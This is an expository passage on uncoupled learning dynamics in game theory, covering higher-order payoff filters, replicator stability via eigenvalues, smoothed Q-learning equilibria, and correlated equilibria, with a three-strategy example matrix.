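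Filters even help in Jordan's game with three separate learners. Suppose each player adds twice an average of her recent payoffs, with weights that fade at rate 10. Small deviations from the equilibrium then shrink at a rate of about 0.25, and they also shrink under this rule in all games close enough to Jordan's. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem covers only rules that depend on current strategies, so it doesn't rule this out. Memory adds diagonal entries to the linear approximation that describe how old payoffs fade. These entries are negative, so the eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

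*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) shows that every filter that is not passive makes the equilibrium of some strictly contractive game unstable. One of the paper's filters smooths payoffs twice and so responds too late to fast oscillations. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors built for this filter, deviations from equilibrium shrink at a rate of about 0.075 without the filter and grow at a rate of 0.05 with it.

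Some interior equilibria resist every stable filter. If the linearized replicator equation has a positive real eigenvalue λ at the equilibrium, a deviation can grow at rate ρ under a filter g whenever

λ[1/ρ + g(ρ)] = 1,

where g(ρ) is the filter's response to a payoff that grows as exp(ρt). As ρ approaches zero, 1/ρ grows without limit while g(ρ) stays finite, so the left side goes to infinity. For large ρ it goes to zero. It must therefore equal 1 at some positive ρ, and play leaves the equilibrium. Abdelraouf and colleagues give an example with three strategies:

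| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| **2** | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | −2 |

All three strategies earn zero at the equal mix. If strategy 1 gains users at the expense of strategy 2, its payoff also rises, and the deviation grows at rate 1. The simple filter above raises this rate to about 1.62 because it makes the players respond more strongly to an advantage that is already growing. The mixed equilibrium in two-population Hawk-Dove also has a positive real eigenvalue, so filters can't stabilize it either.

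The same obstacle appears in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which compares two four-player games that use the same payoff matrices and share an interior equilibrium. In one game, the replicator equation has no real eigenvalues at that equilibrium, and a version of the equation that anticipates payoffs can reach it. In the other game, the replicator equation has a positive real eigenvalue at the equilibrium, and the same version does not reach it.

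Allowing other forms of memory still doesn't provide a rule that works in every game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) proves that for any mixed equilibrium, some gradient rule with enough memory makes that equilibrium attracting. But for every such rule, there is an anti-coordination game in which it fails to reach equilibrium. Making some equilibria attracting may also require unstable memory, whose contents would grow indefinitely without feedback from the game.

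### Settling for a smoothed equilibrium

Players who forget old payoffs can settle at an approximate equilibrium in any game. Under Q-learning at temperature τ, play is at rest when each strategy's share is proportional to exp(payoff/τ). Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that in every one-population game with smooth payoffs, such a smoothed equilibrium attracts nearby play if the temperature is high enough. With n strategies, no player at that equilibrium can gain more than τ ln n by deviating.

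The hidden-parameter argument fails for these rules because their rest points aren't exact equilibria. But lowering the temperature to reduce the error can bring the instability back. In the three-strategy game above, the equal mix is a smoothed equilibrium at every temperature, but it attracts only when τ is above 1. At τ = 1, the general bound on the possible gain is ln 3 (about 1.1), more than a third of the range of payoffs. The actual error is zero in this symmetric game, but players who know only the bound can't be sure of that.

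### Rules for particular classes of games

None of these theorems rules out convergence within a given class of games. Uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games, and smoothed best replies come as close as desired to the uniformly stable equilibria that So and Ma describe. The theorems of 2003 and 2023 each show that no single rule of a certain kind reaches equilibrium in every game.

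Hart and Mas-Colell observe in their 2003 article that restricting the class of games can give players information about each other. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. But in the games near Jordan's, a player's own payoffs give her no information about the parameter that determines her equilibrium strategy.

Uncoupled rules can also reach a weaker kind of equilibrium in every game. In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their choices on a shared signal, and no player gains by departing from the action the signal assigns. Several uncoupled rules lead the long-run frequencies of joint play to the set of such equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell tentatively suggest a "Coordination Conservation Law", which states that there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule.
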